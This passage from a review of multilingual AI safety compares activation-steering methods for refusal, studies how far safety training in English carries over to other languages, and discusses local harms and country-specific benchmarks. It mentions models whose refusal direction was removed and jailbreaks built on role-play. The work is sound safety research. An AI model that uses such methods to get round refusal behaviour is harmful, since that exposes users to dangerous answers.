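If the system refuses requests that score above 5, it handles all eight English requests correctly but refuses only one of the four harmful requests in Khmer. Yet every harmful Khmer request scores above every harmless one, so the AUC is 1 in both languages. Lowering the Khmer cutoff to 2.5 makes the system refuse all four harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, without further training on harm in Khmer.

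The remedy that Aziz and colleagues built on this idea, which they call a few-shot latent gate, works in four steps:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, from 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts per language.
2. Combine the ten directions, so that ten scores describe each prompt instead of one.
3. Train a simple classifier (a logistic regression) to weigh the ten scores, using the high-resource prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. Choose the cutoff for that language with the help of the same local prompts.
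4. When a request comes in, compare its score with the cutoff. If it is above, add the pooled high-resource direction to the model's activations at one layer, which pushes the model towards refusing. If it is below, take that direction out, which makes a false refusal less likely.

The last step adds the same amount for every language. This amount is the difference between the upper quartile of scores for harmful prompts and the lower quartile of scores for harmless ones in the high-resource languages. The model's weights do not change, and generating an answer takes only about 1% to 2% longer.

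Aziz and colleagues compared the gate with two earlier steering methods, using the same data for all three. CAST adds a refusal direction only when a prompt resembles a stored pattern, and AdaSteer adjusts the strength of its steering to each prompt. The researchers measured selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, and averaged it over three models and six low-resource languages.

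| Method | Harmful refusal rate | Harmless refusal rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| Latent gate without local prompts | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Latent gate with local prompts | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

The gate scored well above CAST (54.5 against 33.6), but CAST was a weak baseline because it did no better than the unmodified models. AdaSteer did worse because it made the models refuse more than half of the harmless requests. The gate did best in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language.

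The fourth row is more relevant to the choice between one method and many because it shows a fully language-agnostic version of the gate. This version raised selectivity from 15.3 to 38.6 in Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 in Gemma, and adding local prompts raised it only about four points more in each. In Llama, the language-agnostic version lowered selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0, while the version with local prompts raised it to 41.5. A shared cutoff was therefore nearly good enough in two models and harmful in the third, and a developer would have had to test prompts in those languages to know which.

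The local prompts may not need to be in the target language. In Gemma, a classifier tuned with prompts from one low-resource language worked almost as well on the other five (an average F1 of 0.908) as on its own (0.912). The drop was larger in Qwen (from 0.843 to 0.792) and much larger in Llama (from 0.804 to 0.628). At least in Gemma, the extra prompts seem to supply information about low-resource languages in general.

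Even with the gate, the models failed to refuse a third of the harmful requests. In Gemma, 94% of the failures were prompts that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless, which a better cutoff or classifier could fix. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful but the model answered anyway, even after the method had added the direction. The most extreme case was Amharic in Qwen, where the classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful prompts but the refusal rate rose only from 4.4% to 32.2%. A shared encoding of harm is of limited use if it does not lead the model to refuse, even when amplified.

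GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified replies as refusals or non-refusals. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 92.5% of 600 replies. It mislabeled non-refusals as refusals more often than the reverse, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower than reported. All three models tested have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. The method also requires access to a model's activations, so outside developers cannot apply it to closed models.

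### Why the measurements disagree

The studies by Oppong and colleagues and by Aziz and colleagues share two models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and two languages (Amharic and Swahili). One found almost none of the English signal in these languages, while the other found enough of it to sort harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. The retained component depends on the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts, while the AUC depends only on how individual prompts rank. Suppose the average scores are 5 points apart in English and 0.4 points apart in Swahili, so Swahili retains 8% of the English gap. If individual Swahili scores vary by only about 0.1, nearly every harmful prompt still ranks above nearly every harmless one. A low retained component is therefore compatible with a high AUC, and the downward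 shift that Aziz and colleagues found would itself reduce the retained component.

This cannot explain the negative values. In Qwen, Swahili and Amharic both retained about −1%, so harmful prompts scored slightly lower than safe ones on average. With ordinary distributions of scores, the AUC would then be about 0.5 or less. The choice of layer does not explain the values either. Both groups read the activation at the final token of the prompt, and in Qwen they used neighbouring layers, 16 and 15, though the gap was wider in Llama, at 16 and 10. However, Aziz and colleagues computed their direction from ten pooled languages instead of English alone, which may have made a difference.

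The prompts seem a likelier cause. In PolyRefuse, the harmless prompts in every language are translations of the same English instructions. Oppong and colleagues took their safe prompts from separate datasets for English, Twi and Amharic, and from a fourth for Hausa and Swahili. The safe Twi prompts, for instance, come from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, while the harmful ones are questions. Subtracting one average from the other therefore measures differences in the kind of text as well as in harmfulness.

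In the two-number example, suppose the model represents harm identically in English and Twi, as a shift of (3, 4) in the activations. If the mismatch between the Twi datasets adds (−1, −5), the measured Twi direction is (2, −1), which retains 8% of the English one. The low retention would then reflect the choice of safe prompts, not a weak representation of harm. It is unknown whether this happened in LoDNA, but because it could have, the figures below 10% do not by themselves show that the models lack a shared signal.

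Aziz and colleagues' data have a different weakness. Their harmful prompts are mostly blunt instructions to do something dangerous, and their harmless ones are everyday tasks, so a classifier could tell them apart by topic or wording without detecting harmfulness. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* tested this by training a classifier on English activations from Qwen2.5-7B and applying it to nine other languages. It ran the test once with everyday harmless tasks and once with XSTest, an English test set whose harmless requests sound dangerous.

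| Language | AUC with everyday harmless prompts | AUC with look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Results on a second model, Aya Expanse, were similar. With everyday prompts, the shared representation appears to separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every language in the table, and more clearly than Aziz and colleagues found in most of the languages they tested. With look-alike prompts, it remains excellent in French but gets noticeably worse in Swahili and Telugu and is close to useless in Amharic.

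A local cutoff cannot fix this kind of failure. Suppose the four harmless Khmer requests in the earlier example score 1, 3.5, 4.2 and 5, and the harmful ones still score 3, 4, 4.5 and 6. A cutoff of 2.5 catches every harmful request but also blocks three of the four harmless ones. A cutoff of 5 blocks no harmless requests but catches only one harmful one. A system with this problem could block a user who asks in Amharic how to kill a process on a computer, even if it reliably distinguishes requests about making bombs from requests about baking.

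Poor translation might account for some of the drop, especially in Amharic, which had the worst translations, but probably not all of it. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had translations of about equal quality, but the AUC dropped by 0.208 in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The tokenizer is another possible cause. After controlling for both translation quality and the number of tokens per word, the analysis no longer found a statistically significant effect of resource level, though nine languages are too few to separate such causes. The paper also describes its test set confusingly, at one point calling the harmful prompts "safe requests". Its central finding is plausible but needs replication.

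These experiments support a limited version of the first premise. Models seem to share a rough signal across languages that separates blatant harm from everyday requests, but in low-resource languages the signal is often too weak to trigger refusal. It is much more doubtful that they share the finer distinctions that prevent false refusals.

### Where in the network languages share safety signals

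Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik suggest that the choice of layer matters. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied this across all layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. Their results therefore do not cover the low-resource languages in the other studies.

They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. For each layer and language, they selected the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the language of the prompt. They could then check how similar the safety features of two languages were, and whether a language's safety features resembled the features that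 identify the language.

Safety signals were almost absent in the early layers and strongest mainly in the last third of the network. But the overlap between languages rose sharply in the middle third, where it peaked in Llama and Gemma. A developer who intervenes where the safety signal is strongest may therefore be working where languages have less in common. Aziz and colleagues chose layers in the middle third for Qwen and Gemma, but a layer at the end of the first third for Llama. That earlier position might help explain why a shared cutoff failed in Llama, though nobody has tested this.

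In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, the features that predicted harmful answers also resembled those that identify the language, but in Gemma the two sets were largely separate. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar suppressed the features linked to harmful answers in Hindi, all three models gave fewer harmful answers. Because of this overlap, Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their output in Hindi, and only 76% and 79% of their answers, respectively, were fully fluent. Gemma kept answering in Hindi, and 95% of its answers were fully fluent. When the researchers replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones, the share of lines that Qwen wrote in Vietnamese dropped by 61 percentage points, while Llama's output stayed almost entirely in Vietnamese.

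The same intervention can thus be harmless in one model and make another worse at the user's language. Gemma also refused most reliably in low-resource languages in Aziz and colleagues' tests. Three models are too few to establish that its separation of safety from language is the reason, and Qwen responded well to a shared cutoff even though safety and language are closely tied in that model.

English had the least overlap with other languages in the late layers of all three models. This is surprising, since a direction computed from English affects refusal in so many languages. Both findings can be true, because five features capture only a small part of an activation, and a broad direction can influence refusal without being among its best predictors. Still, the low overlap is a reason to doubt that English is the best source for a shared method. Aziz and colleagues found that their pooled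 direction affected refusal more than the English one in Qwen and Gemma, and by a similar amount in Llama.

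## Whether safety training in some languages protects the others

Researchers can make a model refuse more often in many languages by steering it with an English refusal direction. Most developers rely instead on ordinary safety training, mainly in English. They assume that the change in behaviour spreads to languages absent from the training data, which is called cross-lingual transfer. If it spreads far enough, a developer who trains only in English, or in a few large languages, already has a language-agnostic method.

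Whether safety training in one language protects speakers of another well enough depends on what it is compared with. Suppose English training lowers the unsafe response rate in Slovenian from 70% to 20%, and adding Slovenian examples lowers it to 2%. English training prevents most of the unsafe responses, but without the Slovenian examples, a Slovenian speaker is still ten times as likely to receive one. A good experiment therefore compares English-only safety training with both no safety training and training that includes the user's language.

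### Training models not to write toxic text

Some of the best early evidence for transfer comes from work on toxic text (insults, obscenity and threats). Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then sampled 25 short continuations of each test prompt, using prompts designed to elicit toxic text in 17 languages. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The table shows the percentage of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5, averaged over the languages.

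| Model | Parameters | Before training | After English-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 1.3 billion | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM | 1.7 billion | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23 | 8 billion | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues trained all the weights of the two small models but less than 2% as many parameters in the others. Training also made the continuations less fluent by an automatic measure in all six models, and less varied in most of them.

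To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues examined the neurons in mGPT, which has thousands in each layer. A neuron becomes active when a certain pattern appears in the text, and it makes certain words more probable. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise toxic English comments and used it to find the 100 neurons whose output looked most toxic. Of these, 36 were active when mGPT continued the English test prompts. Some of the 36 promoted related words in several languages at once, such as the words for "sex" in English, Spanish and Russian.

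When Li and colleagues manually turned down these 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons, the average toxicity score over the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. English DPO had a similar effect because it made the same neurons less active in every language. This is consistent with the case for a shared method, since the training weakened a part of the network that all the languages use.

The effect was still uneven. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least, and they also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Li and colleagues measured how often they could match a sentence to its English translation by comparing the model's activations. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages where this worked better (a correlation of 0.73). But the languages where it worked well, such as Spanish and Dutch, also tend to be related to English and use the same script, so we can't tell from 17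 languages which of these factors matters. The experiment included no low-resource languages because Perspective API doesn't cover them.

### Training models to refuse

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied harmful requests in both high-resource and low-resource languages. They machine-translated a collection of English safety examples and trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, which had no prior safety training, on all the language versions together. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource ones were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu.

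Their harmful rate is the number of harmful answers divided by the combined number of harmful answers and refusals. Unlike the unsafe response rate, it leaves out irrelevant replies. They report the share of relevant replies separately. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Relevant replies, high-resource | Relevant replies, low-resource |
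|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base version | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful answers by 20 points in high-resource languages and by about 10 in low-resource ones. Adding reinforcement learning reversed much of this reduction. The reward model scored the safer of two answers higher, as intended, 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

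Multiplying the harmful rate by the share of relevant replies gives a rough unsafe response rate. For Meta's chat version, this is about 32% in the high-resource languages and 21% in the low-resource ones. Speakers of Hausa or Igbo received fewer harmful answers than speakers of Spanish, but only because most of the replies they got were irrelevant. That protection will disappear as the model gets better at these languages.

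Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on one language at a time. Training in a high-resource language made the model safer only in high-resource languages, and training in a low-resource language did not make it safer in either group. These results count against relying on transfer from English, and equally against translating the safety data into a low-resource language such as Hausa.

They suggest that pretraining causes the gap. The base model was about equally harmful in both groups of languages, and the gap opened only after safety training, even though the training data were balanced. In their view, a model pretrained on very little Igbo cannot learn much from Igbo safety examples. To test this, they repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining on multilingual text. With ALMA, the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both groups (68.2% against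 70.6% in the low-resource languages, and 55.0% against 57.4% in the high-resource ones). The extra pretraining helped a little but did not narrow the gap, so the result only weakly supports their explanation.

Bad translation could produce the same pattern. Shen and colleagues used one fairly small translation model for the training examples, the test prompts and the replies. If the translation model garbled the Kamba examples, the language model had little to learn from, however much Kamba it had seen before. They acknowledge that translation added noise, and they had no budget for a good human evaluation.

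### Why toxicity training may transfer better

Training against toxicity and social bias can transfer well across languages, but training to refuse does not. Yong and colleagues list this contrast among the field's open problems, and it has several possible explanations.

The contrast may come partly from the choice of languages. Li and colleagues tested no low-resource languages, and their results suggest that transfer to them would be weaker. Shen and colleagues found some transfer among high-resource languages and none to low-resource ones. Both results would make sense if transfer depends on how well the model connects a language with English. However, Li and colleagues interpret the earlier findings as showing limited transfer of refusal even to Chinese, which this would not explain.

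The tasks also differ. To write less toxic text, a model mainly has to avoid certain words, and a few neurons promote those words in many languages. To refuse a harmful request, it must work out what the whole request is for and then decline it. A request for a phishing email may contain no offensive words. Aziz and colleagues' results for Amharic suggest that a model can also fail at declining, since Qwen2.5-7B answered many requests that a classifier reading its activations had correctly flagged.

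Standards of success differ as well. After training, Llama 2 still produced a toxic continuation for 21.4% of the prompts, and this counts as transfer because the figure had been 55.5%. Most people would call a model unsafe if it answered a fifth of all harmful requests. (The toxicity test is stricter in one way, since one bad continuation in 25 is enough to fail.)

Separating these explanations would require training one model on both tasks in English and testing it on both in the same languages. Neither group did this, but a more recent experiment comes close.

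### English-only and multilingual training compared

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages. Each training example consists of a harmful prompt, a refusal and a harmful answer, all generated by language models. To isolate the effect of training, they started with versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters from which other people had removed the refusal direction. These versions gave harmful answers to about 60% and 68% of the test prompts. The researchers then used DPO to train them to refuse, with different mixtures of languages.

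The paper classes English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. Even the language with the least digital text among these has far more than Igbo or Kamba, so the two groups are labelled "larger" and "smaller" in the table. The figures are average unsafe response rates in percent.

| Training data | Examples | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages |
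|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

English-only training removed most of the unsafe answers in every language, but in the 70B model it was much less effective than training in all 12 languages. In Slovenian, the rate of unsafe answers was 19.8% after English-only training and 1.5% after training in all 12, and in Slovak the rates were 13.5% and 0.7%. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough, even when the categories of harm are the same.

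The training set with all 12 languages is also 12 times as large, so some of the improvement in Slovenian may have come from having more examples, whatever their language. Probably not all of it did, since six times as much data from the larger languages lowered the Slovenian rate only to 11.1%. Nobody trained the 70B model on 34,668 English examples, which would settle the question.

In the 8B model, however, training in all 12 languages gave the worst result in the smaller languages and the worst overall average (3.5%, against 2.5% for English only). Krasnodębska and colleagues write that balanced data worked best for both models, but their figures show this only for the larger one.

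The language of the replies may explain part of the reversal. After English-only training, the 8B model was much less likely to answer in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model almost always answered in the user's language. An English refusal to a Slovak request counts as safe in this test, and refusing in English may be easier for a small model than refusing in Slovak. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers tested without further training, gave unsafe answers to at most 2% of the prompts and almost always refused with the same English sentence. This prevents harm, but users who don't read English will not learn why they got no help. If the model also answers harmless requests in English, it becomes less useful to them.

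Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately, with the same number of examples. The next table gives unsafe response rates in percent for eight of the 12 runs. Each average covers the 11 languages absent from that run's training data.

| Training language | Rate in that language | Average in the other 11 | Highest rate in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 (Latvian) |
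| French | 1.1 | 3.7 | 13.4 (Italian) |
| German | 1.2 | 6.2 | 16.3 (Latvian) |
| Polish | 3.4 | 8.6 | 19.6 (Latvian) |
| Spanish | 0.8 | 8.9 | 23.8 (Latvian) |
| Slovenian | 1.6 | 11.6 | 18.9 (Latvian) |
| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 16.0 | 26.6 (English) |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 22.0 | 35.0 (English) |

Transfer was far from symmetrical. After English training, the model answered 6.2% of harmful requests in Latvian, but after Latvian training it answered 35.0% of those in English. With equal amounts of data, English training protected seven of the 11 other languages better than training in the language itself did. These were Latvian (6.2% against 8.1%), Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian, while German, French, Czech and Slovenian did better with their own data. This is the strongest result here for a developer who has to choose one training language, although it ignores the language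 in which the model replies and some of the differences are small enough to be chance.

Krasnodębska and colleagues argue that safety transfers better between related languages, citing Polish with Czech and Spanish with Portuguese. The evidence for Spanish and Portuguese is fairly good. Training in Spanish left a lower rate in Portuguese (1.9%) than in any other new language, and training in Portuguese left the lowest rate in Spanish (2.1%). Polish training, however, left a higher rate in Czech (5.6%) than in Spanish (4.7%). Lithuanian and Latvian are also closely related, but Lithuanian training left a rate of 13.8% in Latvian, more than twice the rate after English training. How well the model knows a language seems to matter more than whether the languages are related. It would therefore be risky to train in one language per family and rely on transfer to the others.

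Krasnodębska and colleagues also gave the same trained models two multilingual toxicity tests, including the one that Li and colleagues used. The rate of toxic answers fell from about 20% to below 5% with every mixture of training languages, and differed little between mixtures. The 70B model trained only in English did nearly as well on toxicity as the one trained in all 12 languages, but much worse at refusing harmful requests. Since the models and most of the languages were the same for both tasks, the choice of languages cannot fully explain the puzzle about toxicity. The task seems to matter too, although the toxicity tests may be too easy to reveal differences.

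Starting from models with refusal removed may have made transfer look easier than it is. Deleting a direction does not necessarily erase everything a model learned in its original safety training, so the English examples might have reactivated an existing ability to refuse in several languages. A developer training a new model would not have that advantage. It is also unclear how often the trained models refuse harmless requests. The training examples contain only harmful prompts, with a refusal always preferred, and the main tests of usefulness covered general knowledge and writing quality.

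### Smaller studies with less consistent results

Al Sahili (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, ran a small experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning in the user's language before it answers. She started with about 1,000 English safety examples with written reasoning. Training on these examples raised the average share of safe responses to harmful requests in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi from 37% to 66%. Translating the prompts raised it to 81%, and translating the reasoning as well raised it to 83%.

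So most of the additional gain came from the translated prompts. The model trained on translated reasoning often did better than the English-trained one even in English, so adding languages does not have to make a model worse in English. But an automated judge scored all the answers, and the translated training sets may have contained more examples in total.

In other models, adding a language to the safety data had little benefit. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) fine-tuned small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families on either English safety data alone or English and Italian data. Most of the models were less safe in Italian than in English. English-only fine-tuning sometimes did not improve safety in Italian, and it made some models worse. But fine-tuning in both languages repeatedly did worse than other mitigations. Changing the prompt generally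 helped.

Italian is a large European language, so a lack of data does not easily explain these failures. The failures also show that when English training fails in a language, training in that language may not work either. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that training on nearly every mixture of languages greatly improved safety, but their models had started out answering most harmful requests. They also used DPO, while Wu and Brandao used supervised fine-tuning. A developer with a small model would need to test their combination of model, method and language.

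### Damage can spread too

Fine-tuning a model on a new language can weaken its safety in others, even when the training text is harmless, according to research reviewed by Lemofouet and colleagues. Languages share parameters, so training in one may strengthen or disturb behaviour in another. A team that fine-tunes a model to make it safer in Yoruba should therefore retest the other languages afterwards. If several teams adapt the same model one after another, each may undo some of the previous team's work. Keeping a separate set of weights for each language would prevent this, but improvements in Yoruba would then not help speakers of Igbo.

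### What developers report

Many developers appear to rely on transfer, or at least report nothing else. In a May 2025 survey, Yong and colleagues looked at the top models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Of the 24 models with a system report, 20 supported a wide range of languages. Only five had reports that described both multilingual safety training and multilingual red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Some developers may have done such work without publishing it, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the survey.

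Reported safety testing can also leave out many languages. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource. Other developers have since adapted the model to languages outside that list, such as Indonesian. Yong and colleagues note that developers mostly red-team the languages they used in fine-tuning, although a model gains some ability in many more during pretraining.

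Krasnodębska and colleagues tested the released Llama 3.1 models with their original safety training intact. The 8B model gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of harmful prompts in English and 2.3% in Polish, but 13.0% in Czech, 33.7% in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian. Judging the model by its English results would underestimate the Latvian rate by a factor of more than 50. The 70B model's rates were closer together, at 3.3% in English, 7.4% in Slovenian and 5.6% in Latvian. Small models are cheaper to run, so people with little money may well end up using the version whose safety transfers worst. Yong and colleagues recommend that developers say which languages have had no safety training, so that speakers and organisations can consider the risk before they use a model.

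## Harms that depend on place and culture

Cross-lingual transfer can only carry into other languages what the training examples contain. After training on English examples about bombs and phishing, a model may refuse similar requests in Latvian. But those examples probably never mention the Badjao, an Indigenous people of the Philippines whom the school system has left out. The model might therefore treat "Why shouldn't the Badjao be educated?" as an ordinary question.

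Cases like this are the basis of the best argument for tailoring safety methods:

1. Some harms exist only in certain places, or only people with local knowledge can recognise them.
2. Safety data written for English speakers leave these harms out.
3. A model cannot learn from safety data what the data leave out.
4. Developers therefore need separate safety data, and perhaps separate rules, for each language.

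Translated benchmarks cannot test this argument because translation adds no local harms. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), which describes how the XSafety benchmark was built, acknowledges that the translations "may not represent the harm in those cultures". *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published up to mid-2025 and found that many relied on machine translation alone.

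### Global and local harm

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, built the Aya Red-teaming dataset to study such harms. They paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write roughly 900 harmful prompts in each language and label each as a global harm, which people recognise across cultures, or a local one, like the question about the Badjao.

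The instructions to the writers included two more examples of local harm. In one, a mother asks in Persian how to make sure her "little monkey" grows up healthy. The phrase is affectionate in some languages but very offensive in Persian. In the other, someone asks in Punjabi about the best way to consume marijuana. This counts as local because many countries allow marijuana.

These examples raise different problems. An outsider who misses the insult in Persian lacks knowledge that a developer can supply. Everyone understands the question about marijuana, but countries disagree about whether answering it is harmful, so someone has to choose whose rule the model follows.

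The writers labelled 34% of the 7,419 prompts as local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. These shares are rough because, according to the instructions, many earlier submissions had the wrong label. Many local prompts also contain a sign of harm that can be recognised without local knowledge. One Hindi prompt asks how to threaten Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system, into leaving school. A model with no information about caste could still refuse because of the threat.

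### The first direct test

Aakanksha and colleagues then tested whether training against one type of harm protects against the other. They used an 8-billion-parameter version of the model Aya 23 and the six languages that both the model and the dataset covered, which excluded Serbian and Filipino. The procedure had four steps:

1. Take 50 global and 50 local prompts in each language, and have Command R+, a larger Cohere model, write variations on them.
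2. Have two models answer each new prompt, and have GPT-4 pick the better answer.
3. Mix these safety examples with general-purpose ones, so that about 15% of the training data concern safety.
4. Fine-tune the model on the preferred answers, then apply DPO to the pairs.

They did this with only global examples, only local examples, and both. The table shows the percentage of held-out prompts that received a harmful answer, according to GPT-4. The figures in the first row are inferred from the reductions the paper reports.

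| Safety examples | Local harm, fine-tuning only | Global harm, fine-tuning only | Local harm, with DPO | Global harm, with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.3 | 36.1 | 26.3 | 36.1 |
| Global only | 11.4 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 10.9 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.5 | 12.6 | 10.6 | 12.9 |

With DPO, training on local examples alone reduced local harm by 71.1% and global harm by 77.8%. Training on global examples alone reduced them by 59.3% and 66.2%. Surprisingly, local examples worked better even against global harm, and adding global examples to them made the results worse. This may be because many local prompts combine a general clue, such as a threat, with local detail, and so teach both. But after fine-tuning alone, the local, global and combined sets gave results within two percentage points of each other, so developers should see the advantage of local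 examples replicated before relying on it.

The result for global examples matters more to the argument for tailoring. Safety training included no local examples, yet the model gave less than half as many harmful answers to local prompts, though some of this may be due to the general-purpose examples. Step 3 of the argument is therefore too strong. The pretraining data probably included information about many of these groups, in which case safety training only had to teach the model to use it.

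However, the global examples were also in all six languages. The experiment varied the type of harm, not the languages, so it does not show that English examples would have been enough. It also does not show whether the trained model wrongly refuses harmless questions about Dalits or other groups mentioned in the local prompts, because the tests of general usefulness excluded cultural topics.

The benefit also varied by language. Training on both types of harm reduced harmful answers by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi but only 32.1% in French, where local harm increased. Aakanksha and colleagues do not explain the increase. One of their French examples of local harm asks for ideas to expose the incompetence of the French police and get their funding cut, which many people would call ordinary politics. If many of the French prompts are like this one, part of the problem may be disagreement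 about what counts as harm.

Native speakers rated about twice as many answers harmful as GPT-4 did. In a sample from the six languages, they rated 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4. After fine-tuning and DPO, the figures were 30.5% and 14.4%. The native speakers and GPT-4 agreed on only 66.8% of the original model's answers and 79.7% of the trained model's, though Aakanksha and colleagues describe this as a high level of agreement.

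The raters judged each prompt together with its answer, which may have raised their figures. Training removed 46% of the harmful answers by their count and 53% by GPT-4's. GPT-4 also chose the preferred answers for training, so any local harm it could not recognise would be missing from both the training and the results. The paper does not break down the human ratings by type of harm, so it is unclear how often this happened.

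### Tests written for one country or language

More recent datasets cover local harms in more detail. For *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) wrote 321 prompts about harms specific to Indonesia, used a language model to expand them to 1,042, and checked the results by hand. The topics include ethnic stereotypes, disputed history, claims about the supernatural and misuse of Pancasila, the state philosophy. The researchers also translated general safety prompts and adapted the details, so that a "social security number" became a NIK, the Indonesian identity number.

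Even models built for Indonesia often gave unsafe answers, especially in colloquial Indonesian and regional languages. Azmi and colleagues then fine-tuned Sailor2, a model for South-East Asian languages, on 2,014 examples that were specific to Indonesia but written only in standard Indonesian. They report that this made the model significantly safer on a test in standard and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese, with no loss of performance on other tasks.

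A safety test written in a local language may not cover local harms. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents 2,951 prompts that an annotator wrote directly in Albanian. This avoids translation errors, but most of the 11 harm categories, such as self-harm, violence and radicalisation, would apply in any country. Zaghouani and colleagues warn that the test may underestimate the risk because all its prompts are in Standard Albanian, while people often express local harms in dialect and slang.

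A benchmark can use the same list of harms for every language or a separate list for each country. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) describes LinguaSafe as a multilingual benchmark that applies a shared list to native, translated and transcreated prompts. Transcreated prompts keep the intent of the original but replace its names, institutions and references with local ones. A shared list makes languages easier to compare, but it can leave out harms that matter in only one place. XL-SafetyBench instead has 25 types of harm for each country, drawn from that country's institutions, online platforms and laws.

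### Separating language from setting

A localised prompt often changes both the language and the setting, so either could explain a difference in results. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a project of Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, separated the effects of language and setting. The researchers collected 1,235 harmful requests about national security and public safety, most of which used jailbreak tactics such as role-play. They wrote 670 of these in four versions, pairing each language, English or Korean, with each setting, American or Korean. For example, a question about Groom Lake, a US test site, became one about the Anheung Test Site in South Korea.

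A panel of three language models scored each answer from 0 to 100 using a list of yes-or-no criteria weighted by severity, and a refusal scored 0. Suppose a model averages 40 in English and 30 in Korean when the setting is American, and 34 in English and 28 in Korean when the setting is Korean. Moving the setting to Korea lowers the score by 6 points in English and 2 in Korean, so the effect of the setting is the average of the two, 4 points. To measure the effect of language, Lee and colleagues took the 565 requests that had no local references and subtracted the Korean score from the English one.

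Across 14 models, writing jailbreaks in Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, and giving them a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. The researchers had expected Korean settings to get past safety training designed around Western examples. One reason for the lower scores may be that the writers had refined the jailbreaks against American models, and some of the tricks stopped working when translated.

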